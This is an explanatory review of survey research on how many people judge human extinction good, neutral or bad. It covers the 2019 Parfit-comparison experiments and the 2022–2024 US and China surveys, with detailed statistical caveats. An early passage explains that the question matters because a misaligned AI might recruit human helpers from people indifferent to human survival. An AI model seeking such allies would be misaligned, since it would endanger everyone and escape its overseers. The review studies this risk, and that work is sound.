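# How many people would welcome or accept human extinction: the survey evidence

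## What it means to welcome or accept human extinction, and how surveys ask

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Religions have long told stories about the end of the world, many of them about an upheaval that passes. The secular idea that the species might simply die out is much newer. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, date it to the Enlightenment. Research on what ordinary people think about extinction is newer still. Early surveys asked whether people expected it, and when. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, knew of no earlier study that had asked people how bad it would be.

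Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. About one in fifteen chose "good", and about one in three chose either "good" or "neither good nor bad". Either figure could be taken as the share of people who are untroubled by human extinction.

Counting the people who would welcome or accept human extinction matters partly for AI safety. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might need human help, and it might look first to people who share its indifference or hostility to human survival. The "pool" is the people whose attitudes could make them willing to help such an AI. One adult in three would be a very large pool. Even one in fifteen may be a large overestimate, because holding an opinion about extinction is very different from being ready to act on it.

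### Five attitudes that are easy to confuse

A person may expect human extinction, not consider it bad, consider it good, wish for it, or be willing to help cause it. An answer about one of these attitudes can be poor evidence about the others, so each needs its own question.

A person can confidently expect human extinction and still dread it, so questions about expectation don't measure whether people would welcome it. Coleman and colleagues, for example, asked "How likely do you personally think it is that humanity will go extinct" in the next hundred years, and participants typed in a percentage. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, had about 1,500 British adults list the three things most likely to cause extinction within a century. In the survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause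 human extinction, and 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world, which suggests that they were worried about the prospect.

Forecast questions about "the end of the world" are also ambiguous. Nearly a third of 1,409 Americans told the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues that the world will end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. But Billet said in an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, and some mean the physical destruction of the Earth. The share who expect human extinction is presumably well below a third.

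Not judging extinction bad is the minimal position on its value. Schubert and colleagues offered their 183 American participants two answers, "bad" and "not bad", and 40 chose "not bad". That answer covers people who think extinction would be good, people who do not care either way, and perhaps people who feel that "bad" is the wrong word for something that eventually happens to every species. From here on, accepting extinction means answering "not bad", or "neither good nor bad" where a survey offers it.

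To welcome extinction is to judge that it would be good. Coleman and colleagues used the plainest question in 2024: "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct", with a note in brackets that no human being would ever live again. Small changes in wording can make such a question ambiguous. The philosopher Émile Torres invited colleagues to take a survey of roughly 50 questions through *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. One item read "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." A commenter pointed out that this could be understood in two ways. Taken literally, it means that such a world would be better than nothing at all, and a person who loves forests and whales could agree while thinking the loss of humanity terrible. Most people would take it to mean that the world would be better without humans than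 with them.

Wishing for extinction means wanting it to happen as well as judging it favorably. The closest measure in the research literature is the Need for Chaos scale, a set of statements that measures the wish to see the existing order destroyed. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) gives a sample statement that begins "I fantasize about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity" and goes on to a small group that starts all over. This describes a near-extinction catastrophe from which humanity can recover, and someone who agrees with the statement may well picture themselves among the survivors.

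People also say they want human extinction when they mean something else. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, a poll of adults aged 18 to 35 offered several alternatives to a Clinton or Trump presidency, including a giant meteor that would extinguish all human life. In UMass Lowell's *Survey also finds Clinton leads Trump 3 to 1* (2016), 23% preferred the meteor. Joshua Dyck, the political scientist who wrote the poll, said he did not take these respondents literally and interpreted their answer as a sign of disgust with the candidates.

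Willingness to help cause extinction is the attitude that bears most directly on the pool, and it is the hardest to ask about. Animal People Forum's *Would You Press a Button to Make Humanity Go Extinct?* discusses an informal version of the question: would you press a button that made humanity vanish painlessly? It also discusses a variant in which someone else is about to press the button and you could stop them. A person might refuse to press it and also decline to interfere. Answers to either version are weak evidence of how people would act in the world, where there is no painless button and helping would mean effort, crime and the deaths of people they know. Psychologists do measure a general readiness to act, called "radicalism intention", which Bertrams and Krispenz define as willingness to take illegal or violent action for the purposes of groups one belongs to. Those purposes are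 political, and a militant who would break the law for a party or a nation usually wants it to survive.

### Accepting extinction without hating people

Misanthropy, a low opinion of human beings in general, is one route to accepting extinction. Several others need no ill will.

Humanity might die out gradually and by choice. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes an imaginary world in which everyone freely decides against having children, nobody regrets the consequence, and the species dies out without violence. *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2020) applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On that view, the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people count against extinction, but the absence of future people and the loss of civilization do not, so there is little reason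 to object to an ending like the one the Center describes.

Some people see extinction as relief from suffering. The philosopher David Benatar is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He thinks human life is so miserable that it is "better never to have been", a view that Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now* traces back to Sophocles.

Others consider the effect on other species. Todd May argues in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that humans devastate the lives of other conscious animals on a scale that is hard to grasp, and that human extinction would be a good thing if that were the only consideration. But he thinks other considerations matter too, including what would be lost with us.

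Religious believers may look forward to what comes afterwards. Billet told DW that some people expect a utopia and a restored Earth, especially for the righteous. It is doubtful that they are thinking of extinction at all. Torres, replying to comments on Daily Nous, noted that nearly all world religions rule out extinction in the biological sense, because they teach that souls are immortal or that the history of the cosmos cannot be completed without humans.

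Finally, a person may accept the end of *Homo sapiens* because something else would carry on. Torres's survey distinguishes "terminal" extinction, which leaves no successors, from a case in which humans turn into a new, posthuman species. The successors could also be machines. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future, not based on any survey, in which the desire to destroy humanity spreads. One motive in this scenario is a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans without inheriting their flaws. Others are plainly hostile, such as revenge for past genocides or the sense of power in killing everyone.

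It is unclear how far the gentler reasons explain ordinary people's answers. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants what they had pictured, most had assumed a catastrophe that killed all living humans and involved a great deal of suffering, rather than the peaceful ending philosophers describe, in which people stop having children.

### How surveys count rare opinions

To estimate what share of a population holds an opinion, a pollster would ideally draw a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Statisticians can then calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. Most research on attitudes to extinction has instead used opt-in panels of volunteers who answer online surveys for pay. Coleman and colleagues recruited their American participants from one such panel, Prolific, and Rethink Priorities recruited its British participants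 there too. Volunteers can differ from the rest of the population in ways that nobody has measured. Pollsters can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, by age or education for instance, but this won't correct the results if panel members are gloomier or more inclined to give odd answers than other people of the same age and schooling.

An unrepresentative panel matters less in an experiment that randomly assigns participants to read different texts, because the groups share the panel's peculiarities. It matters a good deal when estimating a percentage of the whole population, such as the share of people who would welcome or accept human extinction.

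The answer options also affect the result. When the only options are "bad" and "not bad", people who are unsure have to choose one. If there is a middle option, some people who would otherwise have said "bad" will choose it. About 78% answered "bad" to the yes/no question in 2019, compared with about two thirds in later questions with three options. The format may explain part of that gap, but the samples and years also differ.

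A middle answer is also hard to interpret. It can express indifference, a belief that the good and bad effects cancel out, a view that everything depends on how the end comes about, or simply "I don't know". One philosopher who took Torres's survey reported choosing "neither agree nor disagree" for many of the items, perhaps most, partly because answering them required more knowledge of the future than anyone has. Coleman and colleagues also asked how bad extinction would be on a scale from 1, "not bad at all", to 7, "extremely bad". This scale can't separate people who would be delighted by extinction from people who wouldn't care, because 1 is the right answer for both.

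Researchers use attention checks to exclude people who are not reading. These are questions with an obvious or prescribed answer, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree". Schubert and colleagues dropped 27 of 210 recruits from their first study for failing a check or not finishing. In their first pair of surveys, Coleman and colleagues dropped 13 of 198 people in the United States and 59 of 202 in China for failing the check. Of the 185 Americans who remained, about a dozen said that extinction would be good, roughly as many as the researchers had dropped, so a handful of careless respondents who passed the check could noticeably change the result.

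Even if everyone in a random sample answers attentively and honestly, the result is still uncertain. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of population values compatible with the sample result, allowing only for sampling error. For a share *p* among *n* people, a common approximation is *p* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Suppose 14 people in a random sample of 200, or 7%, say that extinction would be good. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.5%. In a country with 200 million adults, that is 7 million to 21 million people. If 140 people in a sample of 2,000 gave the same answer, the share would still be 7%, but the interval would run from 5.9% to 8.1%.

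A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not reduce other errors, such as those from an unusual panel, an ambiguous question or insincere answers. UMass Lowell surveyed 1,247 young adults and reported a margin of 3.2 points, so its 23% figure was fairly precise for a poll. The poll's author still did not believe that nearly a quarter of young Americans wanted the meteor to hit.

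## The 2019 experiments: is extinction bad, and is it uniquely bad?

Schubert and colleagues published five studies in the journal *Scientific Reports* in October 2019, with about 2,550 participants. In one study they asked Americans whether human extinction would be bad. In the other four they asked people to compare extinction with near-extinction, a catastrophe that kills most people but allows recovery. Most participants thought extinction would be bad, but most did not think it would be uniquely bad. Extinction is "uniquely bad" in this sense if the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. A person can disagree that it is and still think extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

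### Is extinction bad?

Of the 183 Americans in the first study, 143 (78.1%) answered "bad" and 40 (21.9%) answered "not bad". For a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share answering "not bad" would be about 16.5% to 28.4%. Some of the 40 may have thought extinction would be good, but only the later question from Coleman and colleagues offered that answer.

Participants also rated extinction on a scale from 1, "definitely not bad", to 7, "definitely bad". The mean was 5.61, and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the mean, was 2.11. That is a wide spread, because the largest possible standard deviation with this mean is about 2.5, which would require every participant to choose either 1 or 7. Many people must have answered at or near 7, while a sizable minority answered near the bottom.

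Participants supported preventing human extinction slightly more strongly than they agreed that it would be bad. They averaged 6.01 out of 7 on how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, 5.69 on whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it, and 5.43 on whether funding prevention matters more than funding areas such as education and health care.

Some of the 40 people who answered "not bad" must therefore have wanted extinction prevented. Even if all 143 of the others chose the maximum of 7 on the prevention question, the 40 would have to average about 2.5 to produce the overall mean of 6.01. If the 143 averaged 6.5, which is more realistic, the 40 averaged about 4.3, slightly above the midpoint.

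Expectations about the future may explain part of the disagreement. Participants who thought the future would be better also thought extinction would be worse. The correlation was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so these expectations statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in how bad people thought extinction would be. That judgment was less strongly correlated with general optimism (0.32) and with the belief that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence (0.22). The latter belief matters in philosophical arguments about extinction because, if extra happy people do not improve the world, their absence is no loss to it.

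On average, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, with a mean of 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good". In a 2018 talk in London, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert mentioned another preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse. He thought this was good news in a sense, because information might change people's pessimism about the future, whereas a deep moral conviction that extinction is unimportant would be harder to change.

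His reading would mean that many people accept extinction because they expect little from the future, not because they bear humanity ill will. But misanthropy could also explain the correlation, since people with a low opinion of humanity would probably expect it to handle the future badly and also be less troubled by its extinction. The study did not measure misanthropy, so it can't separate the two explanations.

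### Parfit's comparison

The remaining four studies tested a prediction by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as Schubert and colleagues recount it, Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it as obvious that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst. He also thought that the step from 99% to 100% is worse than the step from peace to 99%, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could go on to a very long and good future. He predicted that most people would disagree. Philosophers often cited the prediction, but nobody had tested it.

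Schubert and colleagues made three changes to the outcomes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Outcome A read "There is no catastrophe." Outcome B was "a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and outcome C had the same wording with 100%.

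Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Only those who put A first and C last then saw the outcomes again, with the question "In terms of badness, which difference is greater". They could choose the difference between A and B or the difference between B and C. Anyone who chose the difference between B and C counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

This standard is demanding. Suppose a participant cares only about the deaths in the catastrophe and the loss of all future generations. Let *N* be the number of people alive, count each death as one unit of badness, and let *L* be the badness of losing the future. Going from no catastrophe to near-extinction adds 0.8*N* units of badness, and going from near-extinction to extinction adds 0.2*N* + *L*. The second step is greater only if *L* is more than 0.6*N*, so the participant has to regard the lost future as worse than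 the deaths of 60% of everyone alive, which is nearly five billion people today.

Philosophers who agree with Parfit put *L* far above that threshold. Schubert and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom, who conservatively estimates that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, more than a million times the present population. But someone who thinks losing the future is as bad as three billion deaths would still answer that extinction is not uniquely bad.

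Doubts about recovery make the threshold harder to reach. Let *q* be the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80% of its members. Near-extinction then brings a 1 − *q* chance of losing the future anyway, and the step from there to extinction is greater only if (2*q* − 1)*L* is more than 0.6*N*. If a participant thinks recovery is no more likely than not, *q* is at most one half, so the left-hand side is zero or negative and no value of *L* is large enough. A participant could care enormously about future generations and still judge the step to near-extinction to be the greater one, because they don't expect humanity to recover from it.

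### How many people found extinction uniquely bad

Parfit's prediction was correct. In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw the plain version of the three outcomes (the control condition) gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213, or 23.5%, found extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 18.8% in the American sample and 36.9% among students at the University of Oxford.

The British and American studies also had four other versions of the task, with participants randomly assigned to one version each. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

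| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 of 213 (23.5%) | 27 of 144 (18.8%) | 24 of 65 (36.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44.3%) | 55 of 159 (34.6%) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 97 of 208 (46.6%) | 44 of 153 (28.8%) | – | – |
| Long-term consequences made salient | 97 of 193 (50.3%) | 58 of 147 (39.5%) | – | – |
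| Utopia | 165 of 215 (76.7%) | 105 of 157 (66.9%) | 63 of 82 (76.8%) | 35 of 37 (94.6%) |

The last column comes from a separate study. Schubert and colleagues recruited through the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and through social media groups about existential risk. They kept only people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, which left 71 participants, 14% of them women. Because the control group was small, the 95% interval around its 85.7% is wide, roughly 69% to 94%, but even the lower end is far above the figures for the general public.

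The researchers took this as a sign that the task measures something connected with behavior, and suggested that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. Joining these groups could also lead people to that judgment, since members had probably met Parfit's thought experiment or similar arguments before they took the survey. Schubert and colleagues received funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two organizations close to this community. However, these funders would hardly have wished for the main result, which shows most people disagreeing with a central argument for their work.

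### Why the answers change with the wording

Schubert and colleagues had two possible explanations for the low figures in the control condition. People might be thinking mainly of the victims, which would make the step with four times as many deaths look worse, or they might not be thinking about the distant future at all. Each of the four altered versions tested one of these explanations, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance.

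In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and so to give more weight to the survival of the species. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 44.3% in Britain and 34.6% in the United States. Because each zebra's death counts for less, the loss of the species can be less bad than the loss of humanity and still outweigh the deaths. The higher shares therefore don't show that people value zebras as a species above humanity.

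The sterilization version was about humans again, but the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children instead of killing them. Universal sterility would end the species within a lifetime, much like the peaceful endings philosophers discuss, except that nobody would have chosen it. In Britain, 46.6% of participants found extinction uniquely bad in this version, 23 points more than in the control condition, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 14 to 32 points.

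The American replication was much less convincing. The share was 28.8%, against 18.8% in the control condition, with a P-value of 0.059. (A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the two versions had the same effect.) Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this value is below 0.05, so the sterilization effect narrowly missed replicating at the 5% level. This result depended on the choice of test. The published figure includes a "continuity correction" that makes the test more cautious, and without it the same counts give a P-value of about 0.04. The size of the effect is more informative. It was 10 percentage points in the United States, less than half as large as in Britain.

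Participants in the salience version considered the same three outcomes as those in the control condition, but were also asked in a short text to remember "the long-term consequences" of each. They read that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, but would have none if everyone died. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50.3% in Britain and 39.5% in the United States.

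Schubert said in his talk that this text added no real information and only drew attention to inferences participants could have made themselves. That is true of the statement that extinction leaves no future, but less clearly true of the statement that humanity could recover, since some people in the control condition may have assumed it could not. Asking participants to consider the long term also hints at what the researchers think is important, and some participants may have gone along with it. The 27-point rise in Britain may therefore combine more attention to the future, greater confidence in recovery and compliance.

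The utopia version had the largest effect. Participants read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. If a catastrophe killed 80% of people, humanity would recover to its original size and then reach the same utopia. If humanity went extinct, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. With this information, 76.7% of the British participants, 66.9% of the Americans and 76.8% of the Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad.

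The utopia text changed several things at once by making recovery certain, making the future long and very good, and spelling out the cultural loss. Schubert called it a very strong manipulation and said that a weaker text might not have persuaded as many. Still, the result shows that most people are not indifferent to the future in principle, since most agreed with Parfit when the future was certain to be worth having. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still did not.

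(Some of the test statistics printed for the British sample do not match the published counts. The value for the zebra version, for example, is the same as the American one, and is well below what the British counts imply. The differences are large enough that this does not affect the conclusions.)

People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggested that deliberation may lead people toward this view, which Parfit held, and intuition away from it. But this is only a correlation, and the test measures skill with numbers as well as a habit of reflection. People who are quick with numbers may just find it easier to compare two differences in badness, as participants had to do.

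Schubert and colleagues concluded that people's views on the badness of extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about the question. A paragraph of text doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so a single answer to such a question is weak evidence of anyone's settled convictions. The instability was mostly in how people compared the two steps, and their ranking of the outcomes moved much less. Between 78% and 90% of British participants and between 83% and 92% of Americans gave the expected ranking in every version of the task.

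### Worst, but not uniquely bad

Only people who had just ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes were asked whether it was uniquely bad. In the British control condition, 163 of them answered that it was not, as did 117 Americans and 41 Oxford students. Their answer does not mean that they found extinction acceptable.

Some press coverage confused whether people think extinction is bad with whether they think it is uniquely bad. BroBible told its readers that very few people care whether the human race goes extinct, although the same report mentioned that participants wanted extinction prevented. The utopia text changed how many people thought the step to extinction was worse than the step to near-extinction, but BroBible described it as making more people think that extinction would be bad. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*,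 separated the two questions, reporting that almost 80% of the Americans in the first study thought extinction bad and that fewer than a quarter of the British control group found it uniquely bad.

The preference for survival is limited evidence that people object to extinction itself. A participant who ranks 100% deaths below 80% deaths may be thinking only of the additional people killed, and might not object to humanity ending in some gentler way. The sterilization version partly tests this, because nobody dies in it. In that version, 82.5% of the British participants and 91.6% of the Americans ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. They may still have been thinking of living people, who would all lose the chance to have children. But the great majority did not regard the end of the species as a relief, even when it involved no killing.

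### The people who gave a different ranking

If any participants in these experiments welcomed extinction, most of them should be among those who did not give the expected ranking. In the control condition, this group included 44 of 257 British participants (17.1%), 20 of 164 Americans (12.2%) and 34 of 99 Oxford students (34.3%). The researchers did not ask them to compare the two steps. The article gives only their total number, not how many chose each order, which matters because the five orders other than the expected one express very different attitudes.

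Someone who ranks extinction best and no catastrophe worst either welcomes extinction or has misread the instructions and ranked from worst to best. Someone who ranks no catastrophe first and near-extinction last may think that surviving such a catastrophe is worse than dying in it. This view is understandable, because the survivors would have lost four out of five of the people they knew and would probably face hunger, disease and disorder, whereas a catastrophe that immediately killed everyone would leave nobody to grieve. A person with this view accepts extinction only as the lesser of two disasters.

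Ranking near-extinction first and extinction last suggests a third attitude, that the world has too many people but should not lose all of them. This attitude resembles the Need for Chaos statement about a disaster that leaves a small group to start again. The two other possible orders, from best to worst, are (1) near-extinction, extinction, no catastrophe and (2) extinction, no catastrophe, near-extinction. Both rank extinction above no catastrophe, which is hard to explain except by hostility to humanity, a belief that human life does more harm than good, or careless answering.

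Asked about these participants after his talk, Schubert said he wouldn't read too much into them, because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. He put their share at 10%, somewhat lower than in the published British and American control groups. Carelessness certainly explains some of the answers, but random clicking would have to be very common to explain them all. Someone who orders three outcomes at random has a one in six chance of giving the expected order, so it would take about 53 people answering at random, a fifth of the British control group, to produce its 44 unexpected rankings, even after the researchers had excluded those who failed an attention check. Fewer people would need to have read the scale upside down to produce the same number, since everyone who does so gives an unexpected ranking.

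The zebra version gives a rough idea of how many unexpected rankings were mistakes. Its text was almost identical to the control condition's, so people should have misread the two about equally often. In the British and American samples together, 38 of 418 people (9.1%) gave an unexpected ranking for zebras, compared with 64 of 421 (15.2%) for humans. The difference is about 6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 11). The people devoted to reducing extinction risk had a similar rate to the zebra group, with 6 of 71 (8.5%) giving unexpected rankings across both versions of their task. Few of them can have wanted extinction. A background error rate of around 9% would fit both figures.

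On this estimate, about 6% of British and American participants gave an unexpected ranking for reasons specific to human beings. The estimate is loose because it pools two samples in a way the researchers did not plan, and because some people may find it more amusing to give a joke answer about humanity than about zebras. Not all of the 6% would be hostile to humanity, since some would be people who pity the survivors. But pity for survivors of a mass killing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 13.8% of participants in the two countries still gave an unexpected ranking in the sterilization version, which involves no mass killing.

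The Oxford students' answers are harder to explain. More than a third of those in the control condition gave an unexpected ranking, but only 15 of 97 (15.5%) did so in the utopia condition. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between randomly assigned groups. Carelessness should have affected both groups equally, or perhaps the utopia group more, since its text was longer and easier to misread. Something in the utopia text must therefore have led students to choose the expected order. In that text, survivors are certain to recover, which removes the main reason for thinking survival worse than death. Human life also becomes free of war and misery, which removes a common reason for thinking the world would be better off without us. Either detail could explain the difference. The British and American samples showed only small differences in the same direction, and the Oxford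 groups had only about a hundred students each, so it would be unwise to generalize from them.

The rankings also help to interpret the 21.9% of Americans who answered "not bad" in the first study. Only 12.2% of the American control group gave an unexpected ranking, and that figure includes misreadings. If the two American samples are comparable, roughly one participant in ten would answer "not bad" but still rank a catastrophe that kills everyone as the worst of the three outcomes. Close to half of those who answered "not bad" would then still prefer that some people survive.

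## The 2022–2024 surveys in the United States and China: good, bad or neither?

Participants in the 2019 experiments could answer that human extinction was "not bad", but not that it would be good. Coleman and colleagues offered that answer in three surveys, two in the United States and one in China, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in February 2026. Their figures are the most direct measure of how many people welcome extinction.

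| Survey | Participants | Good | Neither good nor bad | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 | 185 | 12 (6.5%) | 46 (24.9%) | 127 (68.6%) |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 13 (9.1%) | 30 (21.0%) | 100 (69.9%) |
| United States, March 2024 | 251 | 17 (6.8%) | 68 (27.1%) | 166 (66.1%) |

The article gives only percentages, but the sample sizes show how many people they represent.

The 2024 question sets a time limit of 100 years. Extinction that soon would probably cut short the lives of many children alive today, so a participant can't answer just by reflecting that every species eventually dies out.

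For the Chinese survey, professional translators put the questions into Mandarin and a native speaker reviewed them. The researchers recruited participants through Lucid, an online sampling platform. Responses were anonymous and the researchers did not ask about political affiliation, which should have made it easier for participants to answer frankly.

### How reliable is the figure of one in fifteen?

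The shares who answered "good" are based on 12 people in the first American survey, 13 in the Chinese one and 17 in the second American one. If the samples were random, the 95% intervals would be about 3.7% to 11.0%, 5.4% to 14.9% and 4.3% to 10.6%, in that order.

The American surveys recruited from the same panel, Prolific, and gave almost the same result, so it is reasonable to combine them. Together, 29 of 436 participants (6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 4.7% to 9.4%) said that extinction would be good.

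The Chinese share is 2.4 percentage points higher than the combined American share, but the interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower to 8 points higher. The surveys therefore give no good reason to think that extinction is more welcome in one country than in the other. Coleman and colleagues expected Chinese participants to think extinction less likely than American participants did, because earlier research suggested that people in collectivistic societies might worry less about technological risks and be more optimistic about the future. The median Chinese estimate was higher, at 15% compared with 5% in the American surveys, although the difference from the 2022 American sample was not statistically significant.

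None of these intervals accounts for how online volunteers differ from the general population. The Chinese participants had an average age of 35, and only 54 of the 143 were women, so they don't represent China's adults well. Oregon Research Institute plans nationally representative surveys about extinction and other global catastrophes as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in 2025. These may provide better American figures. The project description says that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

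Careless respondents are another source of error. Attention checks removed 6.6% of the American recruits in 2022 but 29.2% of the Chinese recruits in 2023. In 2024 the researchers dropped 7 of 258 recruits for not finishing the survey, and the article mentions no attention check for that year.

The Chinese exclusions could have made a large difference. A person clicking at random would choose "good" one time in three, so if the 59 excluded recruits had stayed in the sample and answered at random, they would have added about 20 "good" answers and raised the Chinese share from 9% to 16%. Some careless people also pass an attention check by luck. Since so many recruits failed, a few of the 13 remaining "good" answers could easily come from people who were not reading.

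The American results are somewhat more reassuring. The share answering "good" was 6.5% in 2022 and 6.8% in 2024, when the researchers apparently did not screen for careless clicking. If careless clicking produced most of these answers, the share should have risen noticeably. But with samples of this size, a real difference of nearly 5 points could go undetected, and screening would not catch people who read carefully and answer "good" as a joke.

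### Why a third of participants did not answer "bad"

In the two American surveys together, 32.8% of participants answered either "good" or "neither good nor bad". In 2019, when there were just two options, about 22% answered "not bad". The addition of a middle option is a more likely explanation for the difference than growing acceptance of extinction among Americans.

Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, reported six experiments in which they offered a middle answer to only a random half of each sample. Offering it substantially increased the share of people who gave a neutral response, as many earlier studies had found.

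If the middle option were the only difference between the 2019 survey and the later American ones, the fall in "bad" answers from 78.1% to 67.2% would mean that about 11% of all participants had moved from "bad" to the middle. Another 15% or so would have come from the 21.9% who answered "not bad" in 2019, with the remaining 6.7% now answering "good". On these assumptions, roughly two in five of the people who answered "neither good nor bad" would have said "bad" if they had been forced to choose.

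This estimate is rough because neither team randomly assigned people to the two formats, and sampling error alone means the shift away from "bad" could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 points. But experiments by Kalton and colleagues give good support for the direction of the effect. The third who did not answer "bad" in these surveys therefore include people who lean toward thinking extinction bad, so they are not directly comparable to the fifth who answered "not bad" in 2019.

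Other people choose a middle answer without holding a neutral view. *Scale mid points* (Martinsson, 2019) discusses a five-point scale with the same middle option, "neither good nor bad", and lists earlier studies that found people also choose a midpoint because they have little interest in the subject or know too little about it. If they do, the answers no longer form an ordered scale, because "I haven't thought about it" is not halfway between good and bad.

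In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people who chose the midpoint of a scale whether they held a neutral opinion or had no opinion on the issue. The vast majority turned out to have no opinion. The researchers call these answers "face-saving don't knows", because a middle answer lets people avoid admitting that they have no view.

Their finding may well apply to extinction. Coleman and colleagues did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so people without an opinion had to choose the middle or guess. Many participants had probably never considered the question.

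If four in five of the Americans who answered "neither good nor bad" had no opinion, only about 5% of the sample would be truly neutral. Together with the 6.7% who answered "good", about 12% would have a definite view that extinction is not bad. Four in five is only an illustration, since nobody asked these participants a follow-up question. People may also find it easier to form a view on whether human extinction would be bad than on an obscure policy.

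People who do have an opinion may also choose the middle because it takes less effort. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* left neutral midpoints out of its questionnaire for this reason. It cites a review by Chyung and colleagues, according to which a midpoint encourages people to settle for the first acceptable answer, especially when the topic makes them uncomfortable or they feel pressure to give a respectable answer. Human extinction is an uncomfortable topic. The paper acknowledges that the literature is divided on whether to offer midpoints.

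### People who avoided the word "bad" but rated extinction as bad

The 2024 survey contains a check on the middle answers. Immediately after the question with three options, participants rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). The average was 5.56, and 185 participants (73.7%) gave a rating above the midpoint of 4, although only 166 had answered "bad" to the previous question.

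At least 19 of the 85 people who answered "good" or "neither good nor bad", more than a fifth, must therefore have rated extinction 5, 6 or 7 (fairly bad or worse) a moment later. The number is higher if anyone who answered "bad" gave a rating of 4 or less. Most of the 19 had probably answered "neither good nor bad", since four times as many people gave that answer as answered "good", and a high badness rating would contradict "good".

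The published figures also imply that no more than 20 of the 251 participants chose 1, the only rating that clearly denies that extinction would be bad. For a rating *x*, the product (*x* − 6)(*x* − 7) is 30 if *x* is 1, at least 6 if *x* is 2, 3 or 4, and never negative for higher ratings. Given the mean of 5.56 and the standard deviation of 1.71, the products for all participants add up to about 890. The 66 people with ratings of 4 or less contribute at least 6 each, or 396 in total, which leaves about 494. Each rating of 1 adds 24 to that minimum of 396, so at most 20 people can have chosen it.

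So at most 20 participants, or 8%, rated extinction "not bad at all", although 85 had not called it bad. At least 65 of those 85 gave a rating of 2 or more.

Some of these ratings may be weak evidence of what people thought, because a question that asks "how bad" presupposes that extinction is bad to some degree. A person who felt neutral might well have chosen 4 because it was the middle of the scale. Only ratings above 4 clearly contradict the earlier answer, and the published figures show only that there were at least 19 of these.

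Even on this cautious reading, the share who accept extinction is smaller than it first appears. About 34% of participants in the 2024 survey did not answer "bad", but at most 66 of them, or 26% of the sample, could also have given a rating of 4 or less. That is not much higher than the 22% who answered "not bad" in 2019, which supports the view that the middle option explains much of the gap.

### Reasons people gave and what they pictured

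In the 2022 survey, Coleman and colleagues asked participants to rate a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad, each from 1 ("the very weakest reason") to 7 ("the very strongest reason"). Among the reasons it might be bad, participants gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die.

The first two of these reasons concern more than the deaths of people now alive. That is compatible with the 2019 results, since a person can mind the loss of the future without finding extinction uniquely bad. But a list can suggest reasons that participants would not have thought of themselves.

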